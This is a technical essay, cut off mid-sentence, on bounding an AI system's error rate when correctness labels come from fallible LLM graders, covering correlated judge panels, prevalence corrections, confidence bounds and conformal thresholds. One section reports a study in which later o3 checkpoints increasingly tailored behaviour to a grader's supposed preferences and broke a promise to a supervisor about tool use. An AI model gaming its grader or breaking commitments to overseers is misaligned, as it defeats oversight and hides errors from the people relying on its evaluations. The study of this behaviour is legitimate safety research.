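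Choosing a grader from a different model family did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained to read truth judgments from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn more by testing a particular grader than by checking who made it.

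They also devised a way to find some shared errors without trusted labels. They asked each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, both have made the same error, whatever the right answer is. The number of these cases is a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it leaves out every case in which both models consistently choose the wrong claim.

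### Why a panel adds few independent votes

A majority vote is much more reliable than a single grader only if the graders seldom make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth.

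For *k* graders whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent graders whose average would be equally reliable. On the main dataset, the correlation between graders (φ) was 0.39, so the nine AI graders provided only 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of graders could provide more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A company therefore cannot use unanimous verdicts as trusted labels when its target error rate is 1%.

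Some of these items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the human majority may not be wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel provided only 2.7 effective votes. Asking the models to reason before answering increased the correlation, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

Larger panels gave similar results. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 graders provided 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on three related tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data and found about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between graders from the same family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be worth using even when it has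 far fewer effective votes than graders.

The company could instead use trusted labels to learn how often each *pattern* of verdicts is wrong, which would account for shared errors. But seven graders with yes-or-no verdicts produce 128 patterns, and many would be too rare to measure. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared a table of these error rates with simpler ways of combining seven graders. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget.

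### Training the gate on the grader's labels

Companies often train a gate to predict whether an answer is correct, and the cheapest training labels come from the grader. If the grader regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the gate learns to score those answers highly.

A gate that learns to predict the grader's verdicts perfectly would accept 9,200 of the 10,000 answers in the example: the 9,000 correct ones and the 200 wrong ones that the grader misses. The true error rate among accepted answers is 2.2%, but the grader marks none of them wrong, so the upper bound on the error rate computed from its labels is 0.03%. Dividing that bound by 0.8 raises it only to about 0.04%. This corrects for a 20% miss rate, but the grader misses all of the wrong answers that the gate accepts.

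Choosing among ready-made confidence scores can have a similar effect. In one test, Ilia and Aziz used a Qwen model's answers to trivia questions to rank seven scores by AUROC, first with human labels and then with automatic ones. Predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the model's possible answers are, had the lowest AUROC with human labels, 0.67. With poor graders, its AUROC rose to about 0.96 on average and it usually ranked first, while the score that had ranked first with human labels fell to sixth or seventh. With good graders, that score usually stayed first or second. A company that uses a poor grader's labels to choose its gate may therefore choose the score that best predicts the grader's mistakes.

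One precaution is to use different graders for training and testing. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses a Qwen model to label the training data and a Llama model to label the test data, so the gate cannot learn tendencies specific to the test grader. However, both models compare answers with the same reference, so a wrong reference answer can cause both to assign the wrong label. The two models may also share other errors.

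### Training the answering model against a grader

Training the answering model can raise the grader's miss rate even if the grader doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training therefore discourages wrong answers that the grader catches but rewards those it misses.

Suppose training eliminates half of the 800 wrong answers that the grader caught in the example and none of the 200 that it missed. The system now makes 600 errors, and the grader's miss rate has risen from 20% to 33%. If training eliminates all 800, the system is wrong 2% of the time and the grader catches none of its errors. The system has improved in both cases, but a miss rate measured before training is now too low.

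A model could also learn to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behavior between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows.

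Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the difference changed little across versions, so later versions had become more responsive to information about the grader in particular. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

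In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

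A model that works toward a grader's approval is more likely to give wrong answers that the grader accepts. A company that certifies such a model with the grader used in training, or a similar one, should therefore expect the grader to miss a larger share of wrong answers than it would for other models. Højmark and colleagues did not measure this miss rate, and their result concerns one family of models.

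### Using error rates measured elsewhere

Since trusted labels are expensive, a company may want to reuse a grader's error rates from another system or subject. The graders' disagreements in the Omni-MATH audit varied with the answering model and the topic, which is a reason to doubt that error rates carry over. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can go badly wrong.

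Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Youden's *J* measures a grader's quality as one minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

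Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other model. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points less accurate to 53 points more accurate. On mathematics questions, the grader's *J* did not differ detectably between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference where there was almost none. So failing to detect a difference in grader quality is not enough to justify sharing error rates.

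Operators sometimes use a related shortcut to judge whether an adjustment to a grader made in one domain is safe to apply in another. They check whether accuracy is similar in both domains. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examined this shortcut in 1,176 transfers between subjects, using eight domains such as mathematics, reading and programming. Thirteen model graders gave each answer a probability of being correct. Afrin and Shihab adjusted these probabilities using labels from one domain, then applied the adjustment to another.

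Two domains can have similar accuracy even if a grader's probabilities are right in only one of them. Suppose that in each domain, the grader gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. In the first domain, these probabilities are right. In the second, the answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those given 75% are correct 25% of the time. Half the answers in each domain are correct, so the accuracy gap is zero, but every probability in the second domain is off by 50 points.

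Afrin and Shihab derived a valid test from the accuracy gap. They subtract from this gap the change in the grader's average score, any average error in the original domain and an allowance for sampling error. If the remainder exceeds a tolerated level, the adjustment must be failing in the new domain. A small remainder does not show whether the adjustment works.

The test also needs many labels to detect failures. In simulations based on the real records, it detected none with 256 labels from each domain and only 13% with 1,024. It worked better to adjust the probabilities directly using labels from the new domain. In the 448 main transfers, a two-parameter adjustment made the probabilities worse 34% of the time when carried over from another domain, but 12% of the time when fitted to 16 labels from the new domain. A simpler, one-parameter adjustment carried over better, making the probabilities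 worse 13% of the time, and fitting it to labels from the new domain reduced that only to 9%.

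## Correcting a measured error rate for the grader's mistakes

The company knows how often its grader marks accepted answers wrong and wants to know how often they really are wrong. If it can also measure the grader's false-alarm and miss rates, it can solve the earlier formula for the true error rate:

$$\hat r=\frac{\hat q-\hat f}{1-\hat m-\hat f}.$$

As before, *q* is the observed error rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *m* the miss rate and *r* the true error rate. Hats mark estimates. The numerator subtracts the error rate that false alarms would produce if every answer were correct. Dividing by the denominator scales up the result, because the grader catches only some of the wrong answers.

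The formula corrects both mistaken decisions described earlier. The good system had an observed error rate of 2.39%, and its grader had a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%. Subtracting 2% leaves 0.39%, and dividing by 0.78 gives the true rate, 0.5%. The bad system had an observed rate of 0.79%, with 0.2% false alarms and 80% misses, and the formula gives 3%. These calculations used the graders' exact error rates, which a real company has to estimate from a limited number of trusted labels.

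### From disease screening to model graders

Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and derived the correction. They also argued that a procedure should be called a test only if it detects disease better than chance. By that standard, a grader must mark wrong answers as incorrect at a higher rate than correct ones. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the grader's marks contain no information about the true error rate.

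*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives an example of how fragile the correction can be. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that one false positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and with one more it would have been negative.

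A negative estimate means the grader's measured error rates do not fit the observed rate. This can happen by chance, or because the validation sample came from a population on which the grader has different error rates. Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. The 2026 paper *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this when it uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers are similar. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the correction subtracts 3.2 percentage points from the observed share and sets any negative result to zero. That is reasonable for describing data, but a company should not read such a zero as evidence that it meets a 1% target, because three false alarms in 94 cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.9% to 8%.

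In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues apply the estimator to model graders and add a confidence interval. The interval accounts for random variation in the grader's marks and in the estimates of its two error rates. It relies on a normal approximation, which they improve by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In the simulations described earlier, they used 200 trusted labels to estimate the grader's error rates, and the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried.

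The method was also tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals contained the human win rate in 95–99% of random splits, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. That may be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a company with a 1% error-rate target needs an uncertainty of a few tenths of a percentage point.

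The estimator uses the trusted labels only to estimate the grader's two error rates, so those labels can include a much larger share of wrong answers than the gate releases. This helps when wrong answers are rare. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with 50% accuracy and varied the accuracy of the trusted sample from 25% to 75%. Their estimate stayed close to the true accuracy, while those of three other methods moved away from it. The company can therefore collect known-correct and known-wrong answers separately, as long as the noise is class-conditional or both sets are representative of accepted answers.

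Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's *J*, is small. Mistral Large's *J* for Gemma's biology answers was 0.09, so the correction would multiply any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler also cites earlier epidemiology research showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the raw one. At a 1% target, a high *J* is not enough to make the correction useful, because the numerator may be a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

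### An upper bound from three limits

For a certificate, the company needs an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence. It can get one by splitting the 5% risk into three equal parts and calculating three Clopper-Pearson limits, each with a 1.67% risk of being wrong. It then puts the upper limit for the observed rate, the lower limit for the false-alarm rate and the upper limit for the miss rate into the formula:

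$$r_U=\frac{q_U-f_L}{1-m_U-f_L}.$$

If all three limits hold, the true error rate is at most *r*ᵤ. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three risks, which is 5%, even if the samples overlap.

The choice of limits follows from how the estimate responds to each rate. Write *J* for 1 − *m* − *f*. Then

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial q}=\frac{1}{J},\qquad
\frac{\partial r}{\partial m}=\frac{q-f}{J^2},\qquad
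\frac{\partial r}{\partial f}=-\frac{1-m-q}{J^2}.$$

A higher observed rate implies a higher true rate, because there are more marks to explain. A higher miss rate does too, provided that *q* is larger than *f*, because each wrong answer the grader caught stands for more that it missed. A lower false-alarm rate also implies a higher true rate, because fewer of the marks can be false alarms and more must come from wrong answers. Lowering the false-alarm rate adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which raises the ratio as long as the numerator is smaller. It is smaller whenever the grader marks wrong answers more often than it marks accepted answers in general.

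Suppose the company measures the good system again, this time with 20,000 accepted answers and a threshold it fixed beforehand. It also has the grader mark 1,000 accepted answers that experts know are correct and 100 that they know are wrong.

| Quantity | Count | Estimate | Limit used in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 480 of 20,000 accepted answers marked wrong | 2.4% | At most 2.64% |
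| False-alarm rate | 20 of 1,000 known-correct answers marked wrong | 2% | At least 1.17% |
| Miss rate | 20 of 100 known-wrong answers marked correct | 20% | At most 30.0% |
| True error rate | Calculated from the three rows above | 0.5% | At most 2.1% |

The estimate is (2.4% − 2%) / 0.78, or about 0.5%, half the target. The upper bound is (2.64% − 1.17%) / 0.688, or about 2.1%, more than twice the target, so the company cannot issue the certificate. Without the correction, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the 480 marks would have been 2.6%. The correction lowers the estimate by almost two percentage points but the bound by only about half a point.

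Most of the problem comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. At 2%, false alarms account for about 400 of the 480 marks. At 1.17%, they account for about 230, and the other 250 must be wrong answers that the grader caught. The next table shows what the bound would be if the company knew one of the three rates exactly and kept the same limits for the other two.

| Rate the company knows exactly | Upper bound on the true error rate |
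|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Observed error rate, 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Miss rate, 20% | 1.9% |
| False-alarm rate, 2% | 0.94% |

Even an unlimited number of additional marks from the grader would therefore leave the bound at 1.8%. Knowing the false-alarm rate exactly would be enough for a certificate. Splitting the 5% differently would barely help. Allotting 3% to the false-alarm limit and 1% to each of the others would lower the bound by about 0.05 percentage points.

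The company also has to find the 100 known-wrong answers. At a true error rate of 0.5%, experts would have to check about 20,000 accepted answers to find that many. Wrong answers are easier to find among the withheld ones, but a miss rate measured there would probably be too low.

### What exactness costs

The three-part bound is cautious because it assumes the worst case for all three rates at once, which rarely happens by chance. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, measured the effect of this caution in antibody surveys, where the same calculation gives the share of people who have had a disease. They used data from an early COVID-19 study in Santa Clara County, California. The antibody test was positive for 50 of 3,300 participants, for 2 of 401 blood samples from before the pandemic and for 103 of 122 samples from confirmed patients. The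 estimated prevalence was 1.2%, close to the company's target.

DiCiccio and colleagues then simulated 100,000 surveys with these rates and sample sizes, and calculated nominal 95% intervals in several ways.

| Method | Interval for the actual survey | How often simulated intervals contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.3–2.2% | 90.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap, which resamples the data | 0.1–2.1% | 89.5% |
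| Combined exact limits | 0.1–2.8% | About 100% |

The exact intervals were about 46% longer on average than the normal intervals, but the normal ones missed the true rate about twice as often as they should have. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) found that most of the interval methods it tested were reliable at a prevalence of 10%, but at 0.4% only its own exact method and one form of bootstrap performed satisfactorily.

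The company faces the same choice. For its data, the formula by Lee and colleagues gives an interval from zero to about 1.6%, while the exact method gives an upper bound of 2.1%. Both upper limits are above the target, so the choice of method does not affect the decision here, but it could if the target were 2%.

DiCiccio and colleagues also describe a less conservative exact method, which inverts a hypothesis test. For each possible true rate, it looks for grader error rates that would make the observed counts unsurprising. If it finds none, it rules out that true rate. The remaining true rates form the interval, whose guarantee holds for samples of any size because the search covers even the least favorable grader error rates. A company whose three-part bound is only slightly above its target could try this method before paying for more labels, but it should choose the method before seeing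 the result.

Exact limits also help when the grader marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch, the grader reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is then zero or negative whatever error rates are assumed for the grader, because the formula can only rescale the marks the grader made. If the company's grader marks none of 1,000 accepted answers and could miss up to 85% of wrong ones, the upper limit for the observed rate is 0.41%. Dividing by 0.15, the smallest share of wrong answers the grader might catch, gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the true error rate, which allows for the errors the grader may have missed.

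The bound is negative when the upper limit for the observed rate is below the lower limit for the false-alarm rate. A negative bound would pass any target, but the most likely explanation is that the grader raises false alarms more often on the known-correct answers than on the accepted answers. The company should investigate this mismatch before it issues any certification.

### The "Noisy but Valid" test

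*Noisy but Valid* (ICLR 2026) uses a hypothesis test for the same problem. Feng and colleagues certify a system only if the data reject the hypothesis that its true error rate is at least α, and they allow a 5% risk of certifying a system that fails its target.

The test uses the translated target introduced earlier, α′ = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)α. For any grader that is better than chance, a true rate below α is equivalent to an observed rate below α′. The company estimates *f* and *m* from trusted labels and calculates α̂′. It then lowers this threshold to allow for chance:

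$$c=\hat\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat\alpha'(1-\hat\alpha')}{n}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n_w}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n_c}} .$$

Here *n* is the number of answers with only a grader's mark, *n*_w the number of known-wrong answers and *n*_c the number of known-correct ones. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%. The three terms under the root are the variances from sampling the marks, estimating the miss rate and estimating the false-alarm rate. The test issues a certificate if the observed error rate is below *c*.

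With the company's numbers, α̂′ is 2.78%. The square root is 0.46 percentage points, so the threshold *c* is 2.03%. The observed rate of 2.4% is higher, so the company gets no certificate. If the company had known the grader's two error rates exactly, only the first variance would have remained, the threshold would have been 2.59%, and the system would have passed.

Feng and colleagues call this difference between estimated and known error rates the "Oracle Gap". They prove that, when the grader has marked very many answers, the test with estimated rates always refuses more good systems than the test with known rates. The gap has a different source at a 1% target than at the 25% target of their main simulation. The table splits the total variance into its three parts for both targets, using the company's grader and sample sizes.

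| Source of uncertainty | 1% target | 25% target |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 20,000 marks | 7% | 7% |
| Miss rate, from 100 wrong answers | 1% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate, from 1,000 correct answers | 93% | 9% |

At a 25% target, the company would improve the test most by measuring the miss rate better, but at a 1% target it would have to focus on false alarms, at least with this grader.

The test is less cautious than the exact three-part bound because it adds variances instead of combining three worst cases. With the same data, the test would certify any target above about 1.5%, while the bound would certify only targets above about 2.1%. A company can rely on this advantage only to the extent that the normal approximation is accurate.

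The experiments used three human-labeled text datasets. For Jigsaw (online comments labeled for toxicity) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), the systems under test were small language models that classified the texts. Larger models graded them, marking an error when they disagreed with a classification. For SafeRLHF, the grader judged whether responses from the model Alpaca-7B were unsafe. Feng and colleagues drew new samples 1,000 times to estimate how often each method made a mistake, and report that the test kept the rate of false certificates within the 5% limit. With capable graders, it also certified good systems more often than a test based on the trusted labels alone.

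These results support the method at high error rates. In the detailed examples from the tweet data, the classifier was wrong 41% of the time and the targets were 30% and 60%. With so many errors, even a small trusted sample contains enough wrong answers to roughly estimate the miss rate. At an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 answers would contain one wrong answer on average.

Feng and colleagues also compared grader prompts on Jigsaw. A combination of prompts caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than either of two single prompts. A company can look for such improvements, but it should choose the prompt on one set of trusted labels and measure the grader's error rates on another. If it uses the same labels to pick the best of many prompts and to measure the miss rate, the measured rate will probably be too low. Feng and colleagues recommend a separate set for this reason,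 or a correction for multiple tests if a company has to reuse its labels.

### How strong the guarantee is

The paper's abstract says that the method "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control", which would mean that the risk of a false certificate is at most 5% for samples of any size. The theorem is weaker. It limits the risk to

$$5\%+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_w}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_c}}\right).$$

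The *O* stands for a remainder that is at most some constant times the expression in brackets. The remainder shrinks as the samples grow, but the theorem does not give the constant. For the company's sample sizes, the expression is about 0.14, so a constant of 0.4 would raise the permitted risk from 5% to more than 10%. The true risk may be much closer to 5%, but the theorem does not prove this, and a certificate should state a proven risk.

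The remainder comes from the Berry-Esseen inequality, which bounds the error of a normal approximation. That approximation is poor for counts of rare events, however large the sample. If a grader raises a false alarm on one correct answer in 1,000, then 1,000 known-correct answers will typically produce zero, one or two false alarms, and such counts are far from normally distributed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose precision when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare, and they suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as an option for future versions.

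The test can issue false certificates too often when the target error rate is 1%. Suppose a system's true error rate is exactly 1%, so it should pass no more than 5% of the time. Its grader never raises a false alarm but misses 20% of wrong answers. The company has 20,000 marks but only ten known-wrong answers. There is an 11% chance that the grader catches all ten. If it does, the estimated miss rate and its variance in the formula are both zero, so the test treats the grader as perfect and sets the threshold at 0.88%. The system then usually passes, because its observed error rate is about 0.8%. Adding the cases in which the grader misses one of the ten brings the total risk of a false certificate to about 12%, more than twice the 5% limit.

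The three-part bound avoids this mistake. If the grader catches ten out of ten wrong answers, the upper limit for its miss rate is still 34%. An observed error rate of 0.8% would then give a bound of about 1.4%, so the company would refuse the certificate.

Feng and colleagues give a real example of a false certificate from a small calibration set. They drew 25 tweets with trusted labels, and the classifier had got eight of them wrong. The grader caught all eight errors but also marked nine of the 17 correct classifications as wrong, a false-alarm rate of 53%. Correcting for this translated the 30% target into an observed error rate of 67%. The actual observed rate was 45%, far enough below 67% for the test to certify the classifier, although its true error rate was 41%. In three other sets of 25 tweets, the same grader had false-alarm rates of 0%, 8% and 16%. The researchers chose these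 sets to illustrate different outcomes, but the spread shows that 25 labels can give a very imprecise estimate of a grader's false-alarm rate.

The theorem's proof supports a limit on the risk across repeated calibrations with new trusted labels, not on the risk for a particular set. The theorem states its limit conditional on the set of trusted labels, but a given set fixes the estimated miss and false-alarm rates, and the proof treats both as random. If a company reuses one unlucky set to test 20 systems, the same error in the estimated rates affects all 20 decisions.

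### Limiting the grader's rates to plausible ranges

One way to narrow the Oracle Gap is to rule out implausible estimates of the grader's error rates. Feng and colleagues did this by restricting the estimates to ranges chosen in advance. In their simplest version, the grader must catch at least half of the wrong answers and reject at most half of the correct ones. In the tighter versions, each rate must be within 1%, 2.5% or 5% of its true value. With these restrictions, the test recognized more good systems, particularly when there were fewer than 50 trusted labels.

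A company rarely knows enough to justify the tight ranges. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, a range that extends 5% of that rate on either side runs from 1.9% to 2.1%. The company cannot estimate the rate nearly that precisely from its 1,000 known-correct answers. Feng and colleagues warn that the risk of a false certificate can exceed its limit if the true rates are outside the chosen ranges.

Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the trusted labels instead, in a method called constrained maximum likelihood. It estimates the system's error rate and the grader's two error rates together, by finding the values that make all the observed labels most probable. Suppose experts and the grader have both labeled a random sample. Let *a* be the number of wrong answers that the grader caught, *b* the number it missed, *c* the number of correct answers it marked wrong and *d* the number it accepted.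 In a larger set with grader labels only, let *u* be the number marked wrong and *v* the number marked correct. The logarithm of the probability of these data is, apart from a constant,

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell={}&a\log[r(1-m)]+b\log[rm]+c\log[(1-r)f]\\
&+d\log[(1-r)(1-f)]+u\log q+v\log(1-q),
\end{aligned}$$

where *q* = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*r* as before. A computer starts from the rates in the trusted sample and adjusts all three in small steps that increase this sum. If a step takes one of the grader's rates outside its permitted range, the program moves it back to the nearest edge.

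The ranges are 75% credible intervals. Each contains the middle 75% of the probability for a rate, given the trusted labels and assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. For the company's grader, they would run from about 1.6% to 2.6% for false alarms and from 16% to 25% for misses. More trusted labels make them narrower. But the company could not use the formula for *ℓ* unchanged, because it collected its known-correct and known-wrong answers separately. The first four terms assume that the trusted labels come from a random sample, so using them here would count the 100 wrong answers among 1,100 as evidence of a 9% error rate.

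The ranges reduce the variance of the estimate but can introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the method fixes both grader rates at single values. The right values improve the estimate, but wrong ones introduce a bias that remains even as larger samples shrink the variance. Once the samples are large enough, this bias outweighs the reduction in variance, and a method without such restrictions becomes more accurate.

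The imbalance between false alarms and misses described earlier also appears in their formula for the bias. At a true error rate of 1%, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate has 99 times the effect of an equally large mistake in the miss rate. Suppose a system is wrong 1.1% of the time, and its grader has a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and a miss rate of 20%. Even with a huge number of grader labels, a company that assumes a false-alarm rate of 2%, half a percentage point too high, will estimate the system's error rate at 0.47%. If it instead uses the correct false-alarm rate but assumes a miss rate of 15%, five points too low, it will estimate 1.03%, which is much closer to the true rate.

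In experiments on Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the strongest alternatives that did not divide the answers into groups. A 9% reduction makes the typical error about 5% smaller. The gains were largest when trusted labels were scarce.

A lower mean squared error is useful for tracking a system's error rate from month to month, but it does not make a certificate valid. Mean squared error counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, so an estimator can lower it while becoming more likely to underestimate. In a certificate, an underestimate can put a bad system into use. The chosen ranges are also too narrow for a certificate, because each rate has a one-in-four chance of being outside its range. The method also uses the same trusted labels to set the ranges and to estimate the rates within them, which Shen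 and colleagues say their theory does not cover.

The company could use wider ranges and find the highest true error rate they allow, rather than the most probable one. Using the three exact limits as the ranges again gives the bound of 2.1%.

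## Correcting acceptance thresholds chosen from noisy labels

The bounds in the previous section apply to a gate whose threshold the company fixed beforehand. Usually the company chooses the threshold with the same labels, so the grader's mistakes also affect which answers the gate releases. Random mistakes make the gate too strict, as in the experiment by Salem and colleagues, and missed errors make it too loose. A correction must therefore hold at every threshold the company might choose.

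### Subtracting the worst case

The simplest correction needs only an upper limit, ε, on the share of labels that are wrong. If a prediction set contains the recorded label 95% of the time, it contains the true label at least 95% − ε of the time, because the recorded and true labels differ in at most a fraction ε of cases. To guarantee an error rate of at most α against the true labels, the company must therefore target an error rate of α − ε against its recorded labels.

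Einbinder and colleagues give a rule of this kind, but both versions of their paper print it with the wrong sign. The 2022 preprint sets the adjusted error rate to α + ε*n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration examples. The journal version doubles the added term and keeps the plus sign. They derive the rule from a theorem that Barber, Candès and colleagues prove in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the theorem as

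$$P(\text{the set contains the true label})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_i .$$

Here *d* measures how much the distribution of the data would change if calibration example *i* and the new example traded places, and *w̃* is the weight of example *i*. The sum is a loss of coverage, so the company has to *lower* α to compensate. With equal weights, the sum is at most 2ε*n*/(*n* + 1), which explains the doubled term.

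Suppose the target error rate is 10% and 2% of the labels are wrong. The rule printed in the journal, which has a plus sign, raises the target to about 14%. This makes the sets smaller, so they may contain the true label only 84% of the time. With a minus sign, the rule lowers the target to about 6% and the guarantee holds. Subtracting ε once, which gives 8%, is enough by the direct argument above.

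The limit also has to apply to individual labels rather than to their totals, because a grader with as many misses as false alarms leaves the overall share of "correct" labels unchanged, however many labels it gets wrong.

In the worst case for a gate, every wrong label is a miss on an accepted answer. If the acceptance rate is *A*, misses could then make up ε/*A* of the accepted answers. The company can use a threshold only if the Clopper-Pearson bound on the observed error rate is at most 1% − ε/*A*. The table shows this limit when up to 0.2% of all labels are wrong.

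| Acceptance rate | Possible misses among accepted answers | Target left for the observed error rate | Accepted calibration answers needed if the grader marks none wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 398 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 498 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 20% | 1% | 0 | No number is enough |

Stricter thresholds are therefore harder to certify, although they are usually easier. Fixed-sequence testing from the strictest threshold would stop immediately if that threshold released only 10% of the answers, so the company should start with one that releases well over 20%. If up to 1% of the labels may be wrong, no gate can meet a 1% target, even if it releases every answer.

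Barber and colleagues' method can reduce this effect by giving less weight to doubtful labels, as long as the company sets the weights beforehand. Suppose it has 1,000 trusted labels and 9,000 from a grader that is wrong 1% of the time. With equal weights, their theorem allows for a loss of up to 1.8 percentage points of coverage. Giving each grader label a tenth of the weight of a trusted one reduces the possible loss to 0.95 points, which is still nearly all of a 1% target.

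Einbinder and colleagues concede that their adjustment "may not be particularly useful". The noise is hard to estimate, and even small noise in numerical labels can bring the distance between noisy and clean labels close to its maximum if the true values vary even less. Correctness labels avoid the second problem because the distance can never exceed the share of wrong labels.

### Recovering the clean threshold from known noise rates

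A company that knows how its labels go wrong can do better than assume the worst. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, study image labels with uniform noise. With a known probability ε, a label drawn at random from all *k* classes replaces the true one. For any threshold *q*, let *F*ᶜ be the chance that the prediction set contains the true label, *F*ⁿ the chance that it contains the recorded label, and *F*ʳ the chance that it contains a random label. Then

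$$F^n(q)=(1-\varepsilon)\,F^c(q)+\varepsilon\,F^r(q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F^c(q)=\frac{F^n(q)-\varepsilon F^r(q)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The calibration set gives *F*ⁿ directly, as the share of recorded labels that fall inside their prediction sets. *F*ʳ is the average size of the prediction sets divided by *k*. The method computes *F*ᶜ on a grid of thresholds and picks the threshold where *F*ᶜ equals the desired coverage.

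The gain is largest when there are many classes. Penso and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They replaced 20% of the labels and set a coverage target of 90%. The table gives averages over 1,000 random splits for one of the scores they used.

| How they set the threshold | Classes in the average set | Sets that contain the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 3.6 | 90.0% |
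| Noisy labels, no correction | 501.3 | 100.0% |
| Noisy labels, corrected | 3.6 | 90.0% |
| Noisy labels, corrected, with a margin for chance | 4.8 | 91.9% |

The 501 classes follow from arithmetic. The sets contain almost all of the 80% of labels that the noise doesn't change. To reach 90%, they must also contain half of the random labels, which requires about half of the classes.

Only the version with a margin for chance has a proven guarantee. The company raises its coverage target by

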